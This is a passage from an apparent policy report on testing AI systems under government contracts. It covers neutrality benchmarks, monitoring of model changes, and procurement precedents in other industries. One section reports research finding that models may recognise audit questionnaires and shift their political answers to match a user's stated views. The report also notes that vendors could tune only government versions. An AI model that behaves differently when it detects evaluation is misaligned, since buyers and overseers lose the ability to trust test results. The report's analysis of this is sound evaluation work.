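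Detecting rare failures requires larger samples. In the earlier example of a federal chatbot, the old model left eligibility decisions to a caseworker in all 50 test prompts. A model that broke this rule on 5% of prompts would still have about an 8% chance of passing all 50. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the agency would need 299 prompts without a failure.

### Why "accurate", "truthful" and "unbiased" are harder

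The calculation depends on graders being able to tell a right answer from a wrong one. They usually can for benefit rules, but "accurate" means little until the contract specifies which questions it covers. "Truthful" is harder to test because a response can contain only true statements and still mislead by omission. To test the GSA clause's duty to acknowledge uncertainty, someone also has to decide which questions are uncertain. EPIC and its coalition partners objected that the June draft used the terms "historical accuracy" and "objectivity" without explaining how developers should measure them.

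If a contract requires a model to be "unbiased", testers may have no correct answer to compare its output with. When someone asks whether abortion should be legal, a tester can check whether the model takes a side, whether it helps both sides equally well, or whether people on both sides find the answer fair. A model can pass one of these checks and fail another.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure political slant

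OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics, each phrased in five ways from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". Another model, GPT-5 thinking, grades the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- amplifying the user's political stance;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side more fully than the other;
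- refusing a political question without a valid reason.

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Emotionally charged prompts produced the most bias, and charged liberal prompts produced more than charged conservative ones. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed any sign of political bias, partly because few users ask politically slanted questions.

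Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests models with pairs of requests from opposing sides, such as one for an essay supporting a policy and one for an essay opposing it. A model gets a low score if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. Across 1,350 pairs, even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% and 94% for two Claude models, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

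Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded models, including itself, for even-handedness, which is a conflict of interest, though it ranked two competitors above itself. GPT-5 agreed with its verdicts 92% of the time on a subsample, while human graders in a similar exercise reached only 85% agreement. Graders that agree can still make the same mistake. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked.

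The comparison was also not entirely equal, because Anthropic tested Claude with its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. If the score is a simple proportion, GPT-5's 89% has a sampling error of about 1.7 percentage points either way, so under a contract that required 90% on this test, it could not be clearly distinguished from a pass.

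Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions, so a buyer can rerun the test. But a vendor can train a model on published prompts. A buyer could publish the method and some examples while withholding the actual test questions until the vendor disputes a result.

### What independent researchers found

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) define a neutral answer as one that wins equal approval from both sides of an issue, at the highest level possible. They recorded the positions of 7,434 Americans on 20 issues and asked them to rate AI answers without knowing which model had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT's default answers averaged 0.72 from the more liberal side and 0.60 from the more conservative side. Claude, Gemini and Llama also leaned liberal, by smaller margins. Grok was almost even, at 0.61 and 0.60.

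Grok's small gap did not mean that people liked its answers. When the researchers told GPT to write one short paragraph for each side and a conclusion acknowledging the disagreement, it scored 0.69 and 0.68. Grok and the instructed GPT would both pass under a contract that allowed a gap of at most 0.05. If the contract also required a score of at least 0.65 from each side, only the instructed GPT would pass. GPT with its default settings would fail, so the buyer could get a more neutral product by changing the instructions, without retraining the model.

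Different methods give quite different pictures of the same companies' models, though the tests also used different versions.

| Test | What counts as neutral | OpenAI's model | xAI's Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Equal help for opposing requests | 89% even-handed | 96% even-handed |
| Stray and colleagues, 2026 | Equal approval from both sides | Liberal side approves more, by 0.12 | Liberal side approves more, by 0.01 |
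| Washington Post, 2026 | Arguments from both sides | One-sided left-leaning answers 80% of the time | Leaned left more often than not |

The Washington Post's results come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* and Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception in the Post's test and gave both perspectives 93% of the time. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), which uses role-play over several turns, seven of eight models leaned left. Grok averaged slightly right of centre, but its scores varied so much that the lean was not statistically significant.

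### Whether models changed after the July 2025 order

The clearest before-and-after comparison is Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, which gave chatbots two political quizzes around autumn 2025 and compared the answers with results from 2024. Of the mainstream chatbots that answered, only Grok had become meaningfully more conservative. It moved right on one quiz but still scored as an "establishment liberal" on the other.

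Purchasing rules probably did not cause Grok's shift, since Elon Musk's views explain it well enough. In July 2025, he publicly called one of Grok's answers "idiotic" and promised a fix by morning, and xAI released a new version the next day.

*Changing Tunes* found a small rightward drift in models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI over 36 weeks of tests, often when a company released a new version. Even if all the tests took place after the order, new training data, commercial concerns or general political pressure could have caused the drift. The questions were also based on real regulatory changes, so the facts needed to answer them well may have changed during the study.

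OpenAI's 30% improvement is also hard to attribute to the order. The company released GPT-5 in early August 2025, about two weeks after the president signed the order, so most of the training must have come earlier. Anthropic had trained Claude on traits related to even-handedness since early 2024 and had reported bias assessments since February 2025. Neither company mentions the order in its post. Stray and colleagues write that AI companies reacted to the order by tuning their models against neutrality tests, but they give no before-and-after measurements.

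Agencies were supposed to be putting the neutrality terms into contracts by the time of the 2026 tests, but most models still leaned left. This is evidence against a large effect on the commercial products, though agencies may receive different versions. Political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that a small change to the prompt made many models seem more neutral to users, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. A vendor could make such a change only for government accounts, and tests of the public chatbot would not detect it.

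The order's effect on documents is easier to establish. OMB's memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires model or data cards, which include benchmark scores and summaries of training and risks, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. Merve Hickok criticised the memorandum in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves. A vendor can therefore comply by reporting its own tests of a model it has not changed. The requirement may be short-lived, because the memorandum lapses in December 2027 unless OMB's director extends it.

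A better study would test model versions from before and after the order with the same questions and settings, in both the public and government products. It would also include a developer that does not sell to the US government, such as China's DeepSeek. If the American models' answers changed and DeepSeek's did not, the order would be a more plausible cause, though other political pressure in the US could also explain the change.

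### Tests run by government buyers

GSA has a testing platform, USAi, where agencies can try models before buying them. It launched in August 2025. By June 2026 more than 25 agencies had joined, and 16 more were due to join by the end of the year (Bordoloi, 2026). Before admitting a model, GSA checks how safe it is (including whether it produces hate speech), how well it answers questions, and how well it withstands attacks, according to FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi, a new tool for federal agencies*.

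Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, explained in FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate* that testers run a model with no system prompt, then with a normal one, then with one meant to provoke bad behavior. This helps separate what the model does by itself from what its instructions make it do. However, GSA approves whole "families" of models, and behavior can differ sharply within a family. Brookings found that Claude Sonnet 4 regularly answered its quiz questions, while Sonnet 4.5 often refused.

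Agencies on the USAi platform can compare models and see which have the highest and lowest bias scores, according to GSA's chief information officer in FedScoop's *USAi tool lets agencies test for AI biases, GSA official says*. The article does not include GSA's definition of bias. Each agency gets its own copy of the platform, and GSA cannot see other agencies' usage data. This protects sensitive work, but when one agency discovers a fault, the others will not automatically learn of it.

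A poor safety evaluation kept Grok off a government testing site but did not stop the government from buying it. In September 2025, GSA (2025) announced an agreement that let agencies buy Grok. *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (The Wall Street Journal, 2026) reports that five months later GSA still had not made it available on USAi, its testing site, largely because of safety concerns. An internal GSA report had found "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". The Pentagon nevertheless said it would soon put Grok on its own platform. The Journal's report mentions no change that xAI made in response to the evaluation.

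Places on USAi also depend on more than test results, as GSA's suspension of Anthropic's models showed.

In March 2026 GSA signed an agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI measurement body. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the center will help develop guidelines for testing before deployment, as well as tools agencies can use to measure performance afterwards. Those tools could help most with contract clauses, because an agency could use them to check the product it has already bought.

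### Models that change after the test

A passing result applies to the system as it was on the day of the test. Notice clauses are meant to reveal when the vendor later replaces the model, but smaller changes also matter. Metaxa and Engler (2026) point out in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* that developers do not consistently disclose changes to system prompts, and that filters or new web content can also alter answers.

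Metaxa and Engler's monitoring project, AI Watchman, sends models the same questions every week. In September 2025, it recorded GPT-5 refusing questions about abortion more often, but the refusal rate returned to its earlier level a week later. A buyer that tested only in August and October would have missed the change. Metaxa and Engler say such data cannot prove why a change happened.

Frequent testing creates false alarms, though. Suppose the welfare office repeats its 200-question test every month and allows 15 errors. A chatbot with a constant 5% error rate fails any one test about 4% of the time, but it has a 42% chance of failing at least once in a year. The contract could require a second test with new questions before any penalty. The same chatbot would fail both tests about once in 500 attempts.

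### Models that respond to the tester

Models may also answer differently depending on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. When the models had no information about the user, their answers were closer to Democrats' answers on 70–77% of the questions. When one added sentence said the user was a conservative Republican, the share fell to 14–43%. A matching sentence for a progressive Democrat raised it only to 85–93%.

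When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models who was probably asking the questions, 94% of the answers named a researcher, pollster or academic, often citing the multiple-choice format. Telling the models that the user was an AI audit researcher barely changed their political answers, which fits the idea that they already treated questions with no description of the user as a test. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong, and their experiment does not show that any model was trying to deceive its testers. But a model could still pass a neutrality test and then give slanted answers to users who state their politics.

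The June draft of the GSA clause let the government run unannounced tests, according to Pullin and colleagues. That stops the vendor from preparing for a particular date, but the model can still detect a questionnaire. The welfare office could make its tests harder to detect by taking questions from real conversations, with personal details removed, and sending the questions through ordinary user accounts. It could also ask each question several times, slightly varying what the user reveals about themselves, and limit how much the answers may differ.

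## Measured effects of purchasing conditions in other industries

No published study seems to compare AI products sold under a particular contract clause with similar products sold without it. There is better evidence on purchasing conditions in green building, accessible technology and defense cybersecurity, although only the green building evidence comes from a study designed to separate the condition's effect from other causes.

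### Green rules for city buildings

The US Green Building Council, a nonprofit, certifies buildings under a scheme called LEED, which awards points for features ranging from bike racks to the clean-up of polluted land. By 2008, 40 Californian cities had adopted green building policies. Most such policies required LEED for the city's own new buildings. Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, asked whether private developers in those cities then used LEED more, although nobody required them to.

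Cities with green rules were larger, richer and better educated than the rest, and their developers might have built green anyway. To account for this, Simcoe and Toffel sorted cities into ten bands by population and six by the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a sign of green tastes. They compared each city only with others in the same two bands, and weighted the cities without a rule to match the number with one. In a group with two cities that had a rule and ten that did not, for example, each of the ten counted as one-fifth of a city. The matched sample had 26 cities with a rule and 180 without, and the two sets no longer differed significantly in income, education or solar installations. They left out the four largest cities, which had no good match, and seven that also imposed green rules on private developers.

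| Increase for each year of the policy | Cities with a rule | Neighbouring cities without one |
|---|---|---|
| Private buildings registered for LEED | 2.1 (about 30%) | 0.15 (12%) |
| Building professionals with LEED accreditation | 9.2 (22%) | 0.7 (10%) |

The percentages are easy to misread because they compare one year's increase with an average city's total for 2001 to 2008, which was 7.4 private registrations in the first group. The rules also added about 0.56 government registrations a year, so there were nearly four extra private projects for each extra public one.

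Simcoe and Toffel think the effect spread through architects, engineers and contractors. These professionals had little reason to learn LEED until developers wanted it, and developers were reluctant to commit until they could hire people who knew it. A city's own projects gave the professionals a reason to learn it. The researchers did not find a larger effect in greener cities, as there should have been if the rules worked by making people aware of LEED, or in small cities, as there should have been if they worked by making existing suppliers cheaper.

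The study also looked at green rules in cities 25 to 50 miles away, which could bring more accredited professionals to an area but should not otherwise influence its developers. Where such rules had increased the number of professionals, private registrations rose as well.

The causal claim is plausible but uncertain. When the researchers followed the same cities before and after adoption, the increase was statistically significant only in the neighbouring cities. Professionals there were gaining accreditation unusually fast before the rules took effect, perhaps because of public discussion. The study also counts registrations, which declare an intention to seek a certificate, and does not measure energy use.

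### Accessibility claims that buyers seldom check

Section 508 of the US Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. For example, images on a website must have text descriptions that a screen reader can read aloud. Vendors usually report how well their products meet the requirements using a standard form, the Voluntary Product Accessibility Template (VPAT).

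For years, agencies often failed to ask for accessibility properly. Nextgov's *GSA Testing Tool to Ensure Tech Projects Meet Accessibility Rules* (2019) reported that a manual review of about 1% of the tenders issued over a decade found that only 10% contained sufficient accessibility language. Agencies now ask more often, but they check much less often than they ask. In GSA's *Findings* for the 2025 fiscal year, 48% of agencies said they almost always put the requirements in tenders, while 30% said they almost always verified what the vendor delivered. GSA's earlier *Governmentwide Findings* put the share that almost always verified at 16%, but GSA has since changed its questions and respondents, so the two figures don't show a trend.

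GSA's *FY 2025 Section 508 Assessment Report* found that only 37% of federal agencies' most-viewed public web pages fully conformed to Section 508 accessibility standards. Agencies had tested just 5% of their software, and 47% of what they tested fully conformed. Agencies with better purchasing practices did not have meaningfully better conformance, which GSA takes as a sign that good purchasing achieves little without later checks.

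Agencies reported these figures themselves, and a single defect keeps a page from fully conforming. Agencies also write many of their own pages, so vendors are not responsible for every failure. No one knows how accessible federal technology would be without Section 508, which may have improved many products that still fall short.

Vendors' own descriptions of their products' accessibility were unreliable in the one small test available. *Assessing the Accuracy of Vendor-Supplied Accessibility Documentation* (DeLancey, 2015) compared 17 vendor accessibility statements (VPATs) for library products with automated scans. Sixteen contained at least one discrepancy, and 37 of the 189 entries the software could check were wrong. Three-quarters of the vendors said their online forms fully complied, but the scans found problems with the forms on every platform. The true error rate may be higher,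 since DeLancey scanned only three pages of each product and did not manually check the remaining entries. One vendor took nine months to supply a VPAT, and another forbade the scan.

*Voluntary Product Accessibility Templates*, an interview study, found that librarians, accessibility specialists and purchasing officers saw the templates more as marketing than as rigorous documentation. Researchers reached a similar view of AI vendors' FactSheets.

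Agencies can also buy a product that fails the standard if it meets the requirements better than its rivals. GSA counted 979 current exceptions of this kind at just eight agencies. The exception is sensible because an agency still needs software when no product fully conforms, but it also means that vendors lose little business by falling short if all their rivals do too.

### Security scores in defense contracts

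The US Defense Department requires contractors that hold sensitive unclassified information on their own networks to follow a federal security standard. Contractors score their own compliance on a scale from −203 to 110, and for years the department rarely checked the scores.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) found security deficiencies at all nine contractors it examined. Some, for example, had weak passwords or had not fixed known vulnerabilities. Contracting offices had no process for verifying compliance and did not always know which contractors held controlled unclassified information. Nine companies are too few to estimate a rate for the more than 12,000 contractors with contracts of at least $1 million. But in 2022 the office found similar gaps at research contractors and again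 blamed contracting officers' failure to verify compliance.

The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which began in November 2025 with self-assessments. Many contractors would have needed a certificate from an outside assessor from 10 November 2026, but in July 2026 the department suspended that phase and kept the self-assessments, as Wakeman (2026) reports in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*. Contractors' security duties remain in force.

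SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports that officials feared the cost would drive many companies out of defense work, and cites an estimate that small businesses would have to spend over $7 billion to comply. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that contractors and others sent the department more than 1,100 responses, over half of which supported the pause. By late October, the department had not restored the requirement, though a task force had outlined short- and medium-term reforms, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

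Some companies are still seeking CMMC certificates despite the Phase 2 pause. In a survey by Redspin, a company that sells CMMC assessments, most respondents already had the certificate or were still working towards it (MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*). Redspin's respondents may be more eager to get certified than the average contractor, but a paused requirement can still affect companies that expect it to return.

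The government has used the False Claims Act against contractors whose security fell short of what they had promised. LOGZONE, a logistics company in Alabama, had given itself the maximum score of 110, according to National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.’s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). Government assessors gave it −170. The company settled for $507,144 in June 2026 with no finding of liability, according to the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*.

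Other companies have paid more. MORSECORP settled for $4.6 million after an inaccurate self-score (Defense and Munitions' *$4.6M warning shot* (2026)), and Honeywell Aerospace agreed in September 2026 to pay just over $2 million (Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement*). A whistleblower's allegations led to an $8.4 million settlement in 2025, according to Mayer Brown (2026). SecurityInfoWatch's *DOJ Doubles Down on Contractor Cyber Compliance Scrutiny* explains that contractors can be liable even without a breach and that whistleblowers increasingly drive these cases. Companies therefore face scrutiny from their own employees as well as from government auditors.

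The settlements show that reporting a false score can be expensive, but determining whether contractors as a group became more secure would require comparable assessments over time.

### Applying the precedents to AI

Four things seem to separate purchasing conditions that changed products from those that mostly produced paperwork: a measurable standard, an independent check, a consequence for failing, and other customers who want the same thing. The three industries differ in too many other ways to prove that these four made the difference.

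| | Green buildings | Accessibility | Defense cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable standard | LEED points | Technical checkpoints | Score from −203 to 110 |
| Independent check | The Green Building Council certifies projects | Many agencies check inconsistently | Some government assessments; outside certification suspended |
| Cost of failing | No certificate, and perhaps lower rent | Often little | Large settlements for a few companies |
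| Other interested customers | Private developers and tenants | Some, such as university libraries | Mainly other defense contractors |
| Main result | More private LEED registrations | 37% of most-viewed public pages fully conform | Deficiencies at all nine contractors in the 2019 audit |

All three industries had a measurable standard, so a standard alone is not enough. For AI, measurable standards are available only for some clauses, such as limits on error rates, and not for neutrality. LEED partly avoids the problem of measuring outcomes by rewarding design features instead of measured energy savings. An AI certificate could similarly confirm that a vendor tested for bias and kept logs, though the product might still be biased.

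Independent checks are harder for AI because the product changes so often, whereas a certified building stays much the same for years. If an assessor needs two months to certify the fraud tool and the vendor replaces the model every six months, an office that adopts each new model immediately will spend a third of the time using an uncertified one. The Defense Department has a milder version of this problem, and its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wants CMMC to rely less on assessments at a single point in time.

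AI is also easier to retest, since a buyer can rerun a saved set of test questions on each new version. DeLancey points out that it would be wasteful and too expensive for every library to test every product extensively. The same is true of cities buying AI. Because a few developers supply most of the models, one shared test could help thousands of buyers, though each city would still have to test its own vendor's filters and instructions.

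The False Claims Act already covers federal AI contracts, but its use in cybersecurity depended on claims that investigators could disprove. The gap between scores of 110 and −170 is hard to justify. It would be much harder to prove that a vendor knowingly failed to make "reasonable efforts" at accuracy, the standard in GSA's AI clause. An agency that wants to be able to enforce its clause through the Act should require the vendor to certify specific test results. Amsterdam cannot use the Act, so it would have to write a penalty into the contract.

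The green building precedent is least applicable to AI in predicting whether other customers will follow the government. Government accounted for 26% of US spending on building maintenance and repair, according to a figure Simcoe and Toffel cite, whereas the US federal government is a very small customer for AI. Certified buildings also earned 3 to 5% more rent, so private developers had their own reason to follow the cities. Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their result where government buys a small share, the direct benefits are few or the standard is already mature.

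Some AI clauses require things that private customers also want. A bank, for example, would like its vendor to keep its data out of training and give notice before replacing a model, so those terms have a fair chance of spreading. But few private customers need the material a city must have to defend a benefits decision in court.

Even when private customers want what governments require, the change may not spread to them as it did in construction. An architect who learns LEED for a city hall can use that knowledge on an office block the next year. The nearest equivalent in AI may be the people who test models and adapt them for customers, because their skills carry over between jobs. But a model developer can confine the change to a government version.
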